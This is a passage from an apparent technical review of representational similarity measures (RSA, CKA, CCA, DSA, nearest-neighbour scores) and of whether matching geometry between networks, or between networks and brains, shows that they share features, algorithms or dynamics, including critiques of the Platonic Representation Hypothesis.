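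Dujmović and colleagues also don't claim that a confound of this kind explains any published match. Showing that would require finding the confound among the enormous number of features in natural photographs. Texture is a plausible candidate. Grujičić points out in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that people recognise objects mainly by shape, while image networks often rely on texture. Yet networks of this type match the geometry of the human region about equally well.

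Defenders of the inference can reply that researchers should choose stimuli in which the features vary independently. In the example of shape and gloss, we could use four objects: round and glossy, round and matt, angular and glossy, angular and matt. The correlation then drops from 1 to −0.5. Likewise, in the pixel experiments, the scores were low in every condition when the test photographs lacked the pixel. A later version of the work, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), calls for more studies that manipulate the images on theoretical grounds.

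Controlled stimuli provide good evidence about the features the researcher varied, but some other feature could still be responsible. Researchers can reduce this problem by searching for "controversial stimuli", on which two models make different predictions. They then don't have to guess in advance which feature separates the models.

The shape network and the gloss network represent the same thing by Laakso and Cottrell's criterion of content. But this doesn't show that they use the same strategy, because the gloss network would answer wrongly if someone painted a round object matt, and the shape network would not.

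### Features that hardly affect the distances

Networks can also look alike because they share one prominent feature, even if they differ in others that matter just as much to their answers. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks with 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, to answer an easy question, whether a particular input was 1, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly, including on new inputs.

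The network produced both answers from its last hidden layer in the same way, through a simple two-way choice. But the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one for only about 5%.

A simplified calculation shows how this affects the distances. Suppose the two features lie along perpendicular directions. Two stimuli that differ in the easy feature have a squared distance of 10, two that differ in the hard feature have a squared distance of 1, and two that differ in both have a squared distance of 11. If the features are independent and each value is equally common, then over many stimuli:

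- the correlation with a network that represents only the easy feature is 10/√101, or about 0.995
- the correlation with a network that represents only the hard feature is 1/√101, or about 0.10

A researcher who knew only these scores would probably conclude that the network did only the easy task. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. RSA rated networks that did both tasks as very similar to those that did only the easy one and very different from those that did only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs.

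The hard feature still affected the network's answers. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann shifted the layer's activity along the direction that carried each feature. A shift along the easy direction could reverse every easy answer without changing any hard one. A shift along the hard direction could likewise reverse every hard answer without changing the easy ones, unless it was extremely large. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller shift, as expected for a feature with so little variance.

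The imbalance has two main causes. Networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier tend to take up more of the variance. When the researchers trained the networks on the hard question first, the imbalance shrank. Networks can also calculate a hard feature in more ways than an easy one, so networks that learn the same hard task can have different internal states.

The second cause makes some of the low scores look less like mistakes, because two networks that reach the same answer to the hard task by different steps have different strategies and should score low. The high score between a network that does both tasks and one that does only the easy task is more troubling, because it doesn't reflect that the first network also does the hard task.

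Researchers can't correct for the imbalance with a simple rule, because its direction depends on the architecture. In one experiment, it favoured colour, the easiest feature to learn, in image networks without shortcut connections around their layers, but shape, the hardest, in networks with them. Ignoring variance completely doesn't help either. In the last hidden layer of the two-question network, all but two dimensions are irrelevant to the answers, so a measure that weighted every dimension equally would mostly reflect noise.

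Causal intervention is the best way to test whether two networks use the same strategy. If changing one feature reverses a network's answer, that is direct evidence that the network uses the feature. No similarity score can provide such evidence. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers can intervene only on features they have already found, usually with methods that favour high-variance features. A strong intervention on one feature may also override others that normally contribute, making that feature look like the only one involved.

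They recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible. In the two-question network, this would quickly expose the problem. Changing the easy feature never affects the hard answers, so something else must produce them. Both the description and the interventions are much more difficult for a brain.

### The same features in different steps

Networks that use the same features can still combine them differently. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann give the example of "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Network G could have one hidden unit for "at least one input is true" and another for "both are true", and output true if the first is on and the second is off. Network H could have one hidden unit for "only the first input is true" and another for "only the second is true", and output true if either is on.

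| Inputs | Hidden layer of G | Hidden layer of H | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Comparing only the final layers of G and H would miss the difference between their hidden layers, because the distances between their answers correlate perfectly. The distances in their hidden layers correlate at −0.79. G puts the two inputs with one true value at the same point, while H keeps them apart but puts "neither" and "both" together.

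Comparing several layers therefore adds evidence about the steps. It might also have exposed the networks that relied on a single pixel, since Dujmović and colleagues compared them with the other systems only at the last convolutional layer. But the comparison at each layer still has the same weaknesses. Correlated features can produce a match at several layers, and an important feature can have little variance in all of them.

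Grujičić argues that even at a single layer, a match between a network and a brain doesn't show that they use the same mechanism, because the match depends on how the researcher measures distance. Correlation distance ignores the overall level of activity, while Euclidean distance includes it. Correlation distance is appropriate if later brain areas respond only to the pattern of activity, but it leaves out part of the mechanism if they also respond to the overall level. Researchers usually choose a measure without testing which is relevant to recognising objects.

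The choice of distance measure can change a study's conclusion. Ramírez and colleagues recorded responses to faces turned to five different angles in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. They compared the hypothesis that each neuron prefers a single view with the hypothesis that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as faces turned 45° to the left and to the right. The single-view hypothesis fitted better with correlation distance, but the data could not distinguish between the two hypotheses when Euclidean distance was used.

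Grujičić concludes that image networks do not yet explain how the brain actually recognises objects. This is fair if the only evidence is a match on an arbitrarily chosen measure. Researchers can work on this problem, and Grujičić suggests checking which measure best predicts whether systems make the same errors. Bo and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 19 vision models. Systems that make the same errors may still use different mechanisms, so Grujičić regards intervening on the neural populations themselves as the best test.

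Grujičić also argues that image networks are not even possible explanations, because they do not narrow down the mechanisms worth considering. This is harder to accept, because a trained network has one definite mechanism, which researchers can inspect and alter, and it does recognise objects. The uncertainty is about whether the brain works the same way. Some philosophers and neuroscientists are more optimistic, including Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who argue that the networks are already similar enough to the visual system to count as mechanistic explanations of it.

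### Testing for the same algorithm without naming it

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine directly whether two networks use the same algorithm. They call a description of the algorithm an interpretation, and any network that fits the description an implementation of it. One network can fit several interpretations, and one interpretation can fit many networks, so comparing a single pair of interpretations gives little evidence of whether the networks share an algorithm. They therefore count two interpretations as equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

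Nobody can list all the implementations, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity:

1. Find the components of each network that have no effect on its answers to the task, and alter them to make variants. The variants should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Check whether the first network's internal states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second network.
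3. Do the same starting from the second network.
4. Repeat both comparisons n times and count how often the network's own variant is at least as close. If the count is s, congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time, so s is about n and congruity is close to 1. If the variant is always closer, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

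They first tested the score on checking a list of ten numbers. They wrote six programs, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and built each into a Transformer. Then they made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The internal states therefore revealed a difference in strategy between networks that received the same inputs and gave nearly the same answers.

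The evidence from real language models is weaker. Sun and Toneva used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia model families solve this task with different sets of components. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which fits those findings. But the families also differ in their training data and design, and any consistent difference between them could produce the same pattern.

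Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. Sun and Toneva found a congruity of 0.48 between how GPT-2 predicts the next word of ordinary text and how it identifies parts of speech. That is higher than the average for the sorting programs, although these two tasks seem much less alike than two ways of sorting.

Sun and Toneva also prove how similarity of internal states relates to similarity of interpretation. Their measure of representational distance, d, is the error left by linear regression in both directions, so it is looser than a distance-based measure. Even so, a large d guarantees different interpretations, after allowing for differences in output and some approximation errors. In the other direction,

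difference between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + error terms,

where κ₁ and κ₂ are the greatest distances between any two implementations of the first and second interpretations.

When an interpretation is detailed, few networks implement it and κ is small, so a close match between internal states is good evidence of a shared algorithm. Vaguer interpretations have a larger κ. In the extreme case, an interpretation specifies only which answer goes with which input. Every network that gives those answers then implements it, however the network works, and even a d of zero guarantees almost nothing. Anyone claiming that two networks share a strategy therefore needs to specify how detailed a description of the strategy they mean.

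## Whether networks with the same strategy have the same geometry

Researchers also take a low similarity score as a sign that two networks work differently. To test this inference, we need pairs of networks whose function or dynamics we know without relying on the score.

### Changing the hidden layer without changing the answers

In the earlier example, network X responds to the inputs s and t with (3s, 4t), and stimuli A, B, C and D are the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A linear network, which has no activation function, can produce this hidden layer by multiplying s by 3 and t by 4. If the readout adds the two hidden units, the network's outputs for A, B, C and D are 0, 3, 4 and 7.

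Let V be the matrix of first-layer weights and R the readout weights, so the whole network multiplies its input by RV. For any invertible matrix Q,

RV = (RQ⁻¹)(QV).

A network with first-layer weights QV and readout weights RQ⁻¹ therefore gives the same answer as the original to every input, although Q has transformed its hidden layer. If Q divides the second unit by four, the hidden layer becomes that of network Z, and the new readout weights are 1 and 4. X and Z compute the same function from the same features in the same steps, yet their distances correlate at only 0.07.

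Another network, U, could have a single hidden unit with the value 3s + 4t and pass it straight to the output. Its four points lie on a line at 0, 3, 4 and 7, and its distances correlate with X's at 0.23. In a regression, X predicts U perfectly, but U explains only 54% of the variation in X. The low score is partly justified here, because U gives the same answers as X but combines s and t one layer earlier, so on a detailed description their strategies differ. Other networks that compute the same function may also differ in strategy.

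### Which pressures fix the geometry

Braun, Grant and Saxe, in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way that a linear network with one hidden layer can solve a task. If the only requirement is correct answers, the hidden layer can take almost any arrangement. In one of their examples, a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, and its hidden states form the outline of an elephant. Additional requirements may or may not remove this freedom:

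| Additional requirement | Distances in the hidden layer |
|---|---|
| The smallest possible error on new data | Free |
| Least harm from noise in the inputs | Free |
| Least harm from noise in the weights | Fixed |
| Smallest hidden activity and readout weights | Fixed |
| Smallest weights in both layers | Fixed |

Noise in the inputs passes through both layers, so its effect depends only on the product RV, which is the same however the computation is split between the layers. The error on new data also depends only on RV. The effect of noise in the weights depends on the split, because the hidden activity multiplies any error in a readout weight, and the readout weights multiply any error in the first layer. Weight noise therefore has the least effect on networks with small hidden activity and small readout weights.

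In the example, the squared weights of X and of Z each add up to 27. The smallest possible total is 10, which requires U's arrangement with its hidden unit divided by √5 and its readout weight multiplied by √5. A penalty on large weights would therefore push X and Z towards the same line.

Two networks under different pressures can still have different geometries. In the hierarchy task, distances reflected only the hierarchy in the networks with the smallest activity and readout weights, but they also reflected input similarity in the networks with the smallest weights. Such a pair would have an RSA score below 1 even though both networks compute the same function.

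The hidden states of nonlinear networks can also be rearranged without changing the networks' answers. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden states for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer to any training image. They also made changes that preserve the function exactly, such as duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding units with no outgoing weights. After these changes, noise in the weights usually did more damage, as the linear theory would suggest.

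Ordinary training tends to favour small weights, so separately trained networks may have more similar geometries than networks drawn from the full range of solutions. Braun and colleagues regard this as a bias of the training method, which a researcher has to justify in each case. Nobody knows which of these pressures dominates in a brain.

### Rescaling the units of image networks

In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) measured how much the scores of large networks change when the networks are altered in ways that preserve their function. Armenta made 50 rescaled versions of each of three trained image networks by multiplying each unit's activity by a random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusting other weights to keep the outputs the same. Armenta then compared the originals with these versions on 25,000 images using nine measures, one of which failed to produce usable values.

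None of the remaining measures of the hidden layer indicated a perfect match. CKA averaged between 0.90 and 0.94 for the three networks, and RSA between 0.84 and 0.96. Procrustes distance was 23% to 30% of its maximum. CCA was not among the nine measures, but it would have been unaffected by the change.

The CKA scores still put the networks in a sensible order. Pairs with different architectures scored between 0.36 and 0.54, and a trained network scored at most 0.06 with an untrained one. However, the size of the drop depends on the factors. If a layer had 2,048 units that varied independently and by equal amounts, factors between 0 and 2 would give a CKA of about 0.75. The real scores were probably higher because many units carry overlapping information, which averages out the random factors. Multiplying just one of the 2,048 independent units by an enormous factor would give a CKA of 1/√2048,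 or about 0.02, so a pair with identical answers could score as low as a trained and an untrained network.

### Fixed points in recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its hidden state back into itself. At each time step it calculates a new state from the previous one and the current input:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

Part of its strategy lies in how the state moves, and two networks can have equivalent movements that trace different shapes.

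A fixed point is a state that stays the same from one step to the next while the input is constant. For example, a single unit whose value h becomes tanh(2h) at each step, where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.96. Near 0, each step roughly doubles any deviation, so the state moves away and the fixed point is unstable. Near the other two, each step shrinks a deviation to about a sixth of its size, so the state returns and the fixed points are stable. This unit can store one bit, because a strong input pulse moves it from one stable fixed point to the other, where it stays until the next strong pulse.

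In a larger network, the movement near a fixed point h* is approximately

hₜ ≈ h* + J(hₜ₋₁ − h*),

where J is the table of rates at which each unit's next value changes with each unit's present value. A fixed point can be stable in some directions and unstable in others.

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used fixed points to compare 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered every combination of four recurrent architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of penalty on large weights, with 30 seeds each.

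One task was to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three channels was +1 or −1, which makes eight possible memories. A typical network had eight stable fixed points near the corners of a cube, and unstable fixed points between them directed the state towards the right corner. The researchers made a graph for each network, with fixed points as nodes. To find the links, they started the network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded where it went.

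The networks' geometries, compared using SVCCA, grouped by architecture and activation function. Their fixed-point graphs were much more alike. In one comparison of geometry, ReLU networks that had learned a task were closer to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. A low similarity score between two architectures may therefore reflect the shape of their activation functions more than what the networks have learned.

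The networks' fixed points agree partly because of the task. Any network that holds eight memories in eight constant states must have eight stable fixed points, just as any accurate classifier must keep its categories apart. The comparison also requires equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers left out networks with a different number, which made up under 10% of the networks in the memory task.

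Results on the other tasks were more mixed. In networks that produced sine waves, the state circled a single fixed point for each frequency, whatever the architecture. Another task was to add up one noisy signal while ignoring a second. All the architectures kept the running total along an approximate line of fixed points, but its structure varied with the activation function. The simplest architecture used a single direction to maintain the total, while the more complex ones used many.

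### Dynamical similarity analysis

Finding fixed points requires access to the update rule F, which researchers don't have for a brain. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry* (2023), proposed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which needs only recorded activity:

1. Record the states of both systems over time.
2. Join each state to several earlier ones to make a longer vector. A linear rule can describe nonlinear movement better in this larger space, and past states can make up for units that nobody recorded.
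3. Reduce the vectors to the same number of dimensions in both systems, and for each system fit a matrix that predicts the next vector from the present one.
4. Find the rotation or reflection C that brings the two matrices, A₁ and A₂, closest together.

The distance is

d = min ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖.

C appears twice because A₂ takes in a state and produces another, and both must be converted. C⁻¹ converts a state into the second system's coordinates, A₂ moves it forward one step, and C converts the result back. Suppose A₁ makes two values fade by 10% and 50% per step. If A₂ makes its two values fade by 50% and 10%, swapping the axes gives a distance of 0. If A₂ makes them fade by 20% and 10%, the distance is 0.3.

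Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks on the three-channel memory task. A simple classifier could identify a network's architecture from Procrustes distances, but it did little better than chance with DSA distances. They also tested the opposite case with three systems that make decisions differently: one settles into either of two states, one adds up evidence along a line, and one gradually loses the evidence. They chose inputs that gave all three the same average path. Procrustes distance could not separate the systems, but DSA separated them almost perfectly by how random disturbances grew or faded.

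DSA can also misjudge whether two systems have the same dynamics. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) starts from conjugacy, the standard criterion for equivalent dynamics. Two systems are conjugate if we can relabel the states of one so that its steps become the steps of the other. Such a relabelling may bend the state space, and then the right alignment of the two matrices need not be a rotation, so the DSA distance can be large even though the dynamics match. The distance can also be small when the dynamics differ, because a rotation may align the matrices even if no relabelling of the states would.

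Their alternative considers only alignments that come from a relabelling. It identified systems as conjugate when DSA did not, but the researchers had supplied a family of relabellings that included the correct one. With brain recordings, they would have to guess the family. Conjugacy is also a very permissive standard that ignores some important differences, such as one memory forgetting twice as fast as another. A value that shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step is conjugate to one that shrinks to 0.81, because squaring the first value and keeping its sign gives the second.

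Other researchers have changed the method. *InputDSA* accounts for inputs, since the original can rate two similar systems as different if they receive different inputs. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) searches for a smooth mapping between the two systems' movements.

### How much recurrent solutions vary

Later work shows that shared dynamics are not guaranteed either. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks trained with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions on several tasks. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls this variation solution degeneracy and measures it in the behaviour, dynamics and weights of 3,400 networks trained on four tasks. In *Multiple mechanisms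 of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on a single task again developed several internal structures, although one group of units that produced a slow rhythm remained largely independent in most runs.

Researchers can also look for unusual solutions deliberately. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalises each new network if a linear map can predict its activity from that of earlier networks. The resulting networks stored information in patterns of activity that changed over time, rather than in stable fixed points, and they sometimes did better than the usual solutions on difficult new conditions. The tasks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used therefore do not require the fixed points they found, although ordinary training typically produces them.

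In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) explain what might favour one solution over another. Their linear network receives a number and has to reproduce it after a delay. If the weights must be small, the best network holds the number as slowly fading activity along one direction. If total activity must be small, the best networks pass the number through a chain of many directions and amplify it just before the answer is due. A longer chain needs less activity but larger weights, so its best length depends on how strongly each is penalised relative to the other.

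Holding a number and passing it along are different strategies, so a low score between these networks would be correct. But in the low-activity networks, the directions with the most variance were not the ones that most influenced the output. A score could therefore fail to reflect important activity, as happened with the networks that answered an easy and a hard question. Low activity also made the networks more sensitive to noise, so a system that has to keep activity low and still be reliable may end up with a compromise.

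### Language models with similar outputs

A language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. If f(x) is the vector in its last hidden layer for the text x, and g(y) is a vector of learned weights for the token y, then the logit is the inner product f(x)·g(y). The model turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Image classifiers often work the same way, with classes instead of tokens.

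Earlier theorems show that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and the vectors in one of the models span all m dimensions of its last layer, then an invertible linear map turns one model's last layer into the other's. As with X and Z, this map guarantees a perfect CCA score but not equal distances.

Real models never match exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, extend the result to models with similar logits. Let D² be the average squared distance between the two models' lists of logits, after shifting each list to average zero. Then

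mean CCA ≥ 1 − D² / (mμ),

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits in the mth most variable direction. If m is 10 and both μ and D² are 2, the mean CCA is at least 0.9.

The result applies only to the last hidden layer, which must have the same number of dimensions in both models, though the rest of their architectures can differ. The models must also have more tokens or classes than dimensions in that layer, and μ must be above zero. Most language models have large enough vocabularies, but many image classifiers have too few classes.

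Two models with similar probabilities do not necessarily have similar geometry. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, is the average of log(p/q) over the outcomes, weighted by p, where p and q are an outcome's probabilities in the first and second models. Very unlikely outcomes therefore contribute almost nothing to it. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the rarer one has a probability of one in a million in the first model and one in a billion in the second. The KL divergence is about 0.000006, but D² is about 24, because logits depend on the logarithm of the probability. A model's vectors can change a lot to produce such a difference in logits.

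If neither model ever gives any token a probability below τ, and τ is less than 1/3, KL divergence does limit the logit distance:

D² ≤ (4(ln τ)² / τ) × KL.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of KL is at least 23 million. Even with a KL divergence of 0.001, the upper bound on D² would be at least 23,000, so in practice the formula constrains the hidden layer very little.

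Nielsen and colleagues tested this by training student networks to imitate a teacher. One teacher classified pictures of birds into 33 classes, and a linear readout of its last layer could also identify which of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour, each picture showed. Some students learned to match the teacher's probabilities, and others its logits:

| Network | Correct bird class | Correct attribute | Mean CCA with the teacher |
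|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student matching probabilities (KL) | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student matching logits (absolute differences) | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student matching logits (squared differences) | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing would identify about 3% of the attributes. The student trained on probabilities was the best at naming birds, but its last layer had lost almost all the linearly readable information about their attributes. Its low CCA score therefore reflected a real difference in what a later layer could read out.

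The experiment shows that matching logits preserved the hidden layer better, but the students that matched logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. The experiment therefore does not show how different two students would be if their probabilities were equally close to the teacher's. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested language models.

For models that meet the conditions, the theorem also implies that if the mean CCA between their last layers is well below 1, their logits differ by at least a calculable amount. The models therefore do not compute quite the same function, but the difference may be limited to tokens that both models almost never produce.

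## How far different architectures converge

Networks that compute the same function can have very different geometries, but separately trained networks might still tend to end up with similar ones. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, training objectives and kinds of data are converging on a single geometry, and that they come closer to it as they become larger and more capable. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and text are like shadows of one world, so a good enough model of either should recover that world's statistical structure.

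### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measure agreement with a mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each stimulus, they list its k nearest neighbours in each network, count the stimuli that appear in both lists, and divide by k. The score is the average over all stimuli.

In the four-stimulus example, A's nearest neighbour is B in network X and C in network Z. The other three stimuli also have different nearest neighbours in the two networks, so the score for k = 1 is 0. For k = 2, every stimulus has the same two neighbours in both networks (B and C for A), so the score is 1. The score ignores distances and the order of the k neighbours, and it can depend heavily on k. For n stimuli, unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average. Soares and colleagues proved that, if there are no ties, their triplet index is 1 exactly when the neighbour score is 1 for every k from 1 to n − 2.

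Huh and colleagues chose this score after CKA showed only a very weak trend. They argue that the exact distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using each photograph's 10 nearest neighbors (k = 10). Models that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks agreed more with one another. However, 60 of the 78 were convolutional networks of two standard designs, trained with similar objectives on different sets of images, many of them synthetic. The weaker models may have disagreed partly because they were trained on such different images.

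Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models. They gave the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the pictures' captions, then measured how many of each picture's ten nearest neighbours matched its caption's. For each pair of models, they reported the score for the best-matching pair of layers. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two matching neighbours out of ten on average. Chance would give about 0.01, so the two kinds of model clearly share something. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

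This experiment varied the data and the training objective much more than the architecture. All the language models and vision models were Transformers.

### Why convergence might happen

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves networks less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best solution, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which could stop large networks from each using their extra capacity differently.

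They also describe an idealised world in which convergence must happen. Some networks learn by contrast, which means that they learn to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. With enough data and capacity, the inner product of the network's internal states for observations a and b becomes, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If they occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the value is log 4, or about 1.39. Suppose that a camera and a written record each register every event in the world, with a different picture and a different sentence for each event. The pictures then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so a network trained on either ends up with the same inner products and therefore the same distances.

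Research on colour gives some support to the idea that different systems converge. Huh and colleagues arranged colours in two ways, first by how often they appear near each other in photographs, and then by the internal states of language models given colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched human judgments of which colours look alike. As with Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks, very different inputs led to similar arrangements.

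The argument requires a one-to-one match between observations and events, which real captions don't provide. A caption may leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture shows "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues credit to a reviewer. They suggest that the amount of information a picture and its caption share limits convergence. More detailed captions raised the scores, which is consistent with this.

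### Correcting the scores for chance

Larger models have wider layers and more of them, and both can raise scores by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with their shuffling correction, which accounts for both effects. They used 204 pairs of vision and language models, and the same number of pictures.

After the correction, linear CKA's correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and Procrustes distance's fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which stimuli are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis because Aristotle wrote about relations among things.

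With a correlation of 0.45, the trend in CKA may have weakened rather than vanished. But the 204 pairs involve only 12 language models, which makes it hard to tell a modest trend from none. The correction removes most of the evidence that the global geometries become more similar as models improve, but it does not show that they are unrelated.

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only nearby stimuli but still depends on how near they are. After correction, it showed no alignment. The networks seemed to match in which stimuli were neighbours but not in the distances between them.

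### Shared links and shared distances

Given that result, the important difference may be between neighbours and distances rather than between local and global structure. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so comparing the two scores can't show which difference matters. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances.

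One way to compare two networks is to connect the stimuli in each by a minimum spanning tree. To build the tree, we link the two closest stimuli, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any pair already connected through other links. Connecting all n stimuli takes n − 1 links. The score is the fraction of these links that appear in both trees. In the four-stimulus example, taking ties in alphabetical order, the tree for X has the links A–B, C–D and A–C, and the tree for Z has A–C, B–D and A–B. They share two of three links, so the score is 2/3.

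You and colleagues applied this to the 1,024 pictures and captions, with the same correction for chance. All 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and more capable models generally shared more. You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

However, the tree is less global than this suggests. If no two distances are equal, it always includes the link from each stimulus to its nearest neighbour. A single link can join at most two stimuli to their nearest neighbours, so more than half of the links in any tree are of this kind. The tree score and the neighbour score should therefore be closely correlated, and their rank correlation across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

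The second part of the study tested distances. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well its length matches in the two networks:

weight = exp(−|log(length in first network / length in second)| / τ).

Each network's distances were first divided by a typical long distance in that network to remove differences in scale. A small τ requires close agreement.

| τ | Weight of a link 10% longer in one network | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
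|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores fall at nearly the same rate for local and global links, which supports the view of You et al. that the distinction between links and distances matters more than scale. The trend with model size also flattens as τ shrinks. You et al. found the same pattern with videos and text, and with distances adjusted for the local shape of the data.

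Distances can be similar even when the scores fall, because at the strictest settings a score depends mostly on the few links whose lengths happen to match almost exactly. As a rough check, if the mismatches follow an exponential distribution and average about 17%, the formula predicts that the neighbour score would keep 86%, 38% and 6%, very close to the measured values. So the lengths of shared links may typically agree to within about a sixth. That is far from complete disagreement, though it could be less impressive than it sounds, because distances in spaces with many dimensions tend to be similar anyway.

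### Larger sets of pictures

Both re-examinations kept the original set size of 1,024 pictures and still used k = 10 for the neighbour score, so a picture's neighbours make up about 1% of the set. If a set contains only a few cars, any car is likely to be a neighbour of any other in both a vision model and a language model.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, looked for the neighbours of the same 1,024 pictures and captions in much larger sets. With more candidates, the nearest neighbours in each model are closer, but they differ more between vision and language models. For a picture of a car, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption in a language model describes the same make of car. For one vision model and one language model, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among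 15 million pictures. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Many of the matches that remained in the larger sets were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same kind, because any two imperfectly matched networks might disagree more about finer distinctions. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so the steep fall occurred only between vision models and language models.

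When k was always 1% of the set, the scores for pictures and text stayed stable as the set grew. Among a million pictures, the trend with language ability disappeared with k = 10 and returned with k at 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement found by Gröger and colleagues is agreement about broad categories. By their account, the neighbour score that survived correction and the global measures that did not both measure the same coarse overlap.

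They also tested whether the original trend continued in newer language models. It partly continued on the measures of language ability that Huh and colleagues had used, such as predicting text, but not on four tests of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average would have. The alignment seemed to have levelled off, although the test compared all the language models with a single family of vision models.

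Captions omit details, so a low score could mean that the language model never received those details. Koepke and colleagues therefore used captions of up to 500 words, generated by Google's Gemini model, for a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Agreement between vision and language models then reached 83–92% of the agreement among vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. The models agreed best about the few directions in which the stimuli vary most, and those directions dominate CKA.

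When the researchers calculated RSA separately within each class, agreement between language and vision models reached 77–85% of the level among vision models, a higher percentage than for the overall arrangement. This suggests that the models share more than broad categories, since they also represent some of the same pictures within a class as most alike. Even a 500-word description leaves out much of a photograph, so the experiment cannot completely separate missing information from different ways of arranging the same information.

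### Separating the causes

Two networks could have similar patterns of distances between internal states because they share an architecture, an objective, training data or a task, or because the researcher's stimuli would produce similar patterns in most networks. These causes are hard to separate in collections of existing models, since models that share one usually share others.

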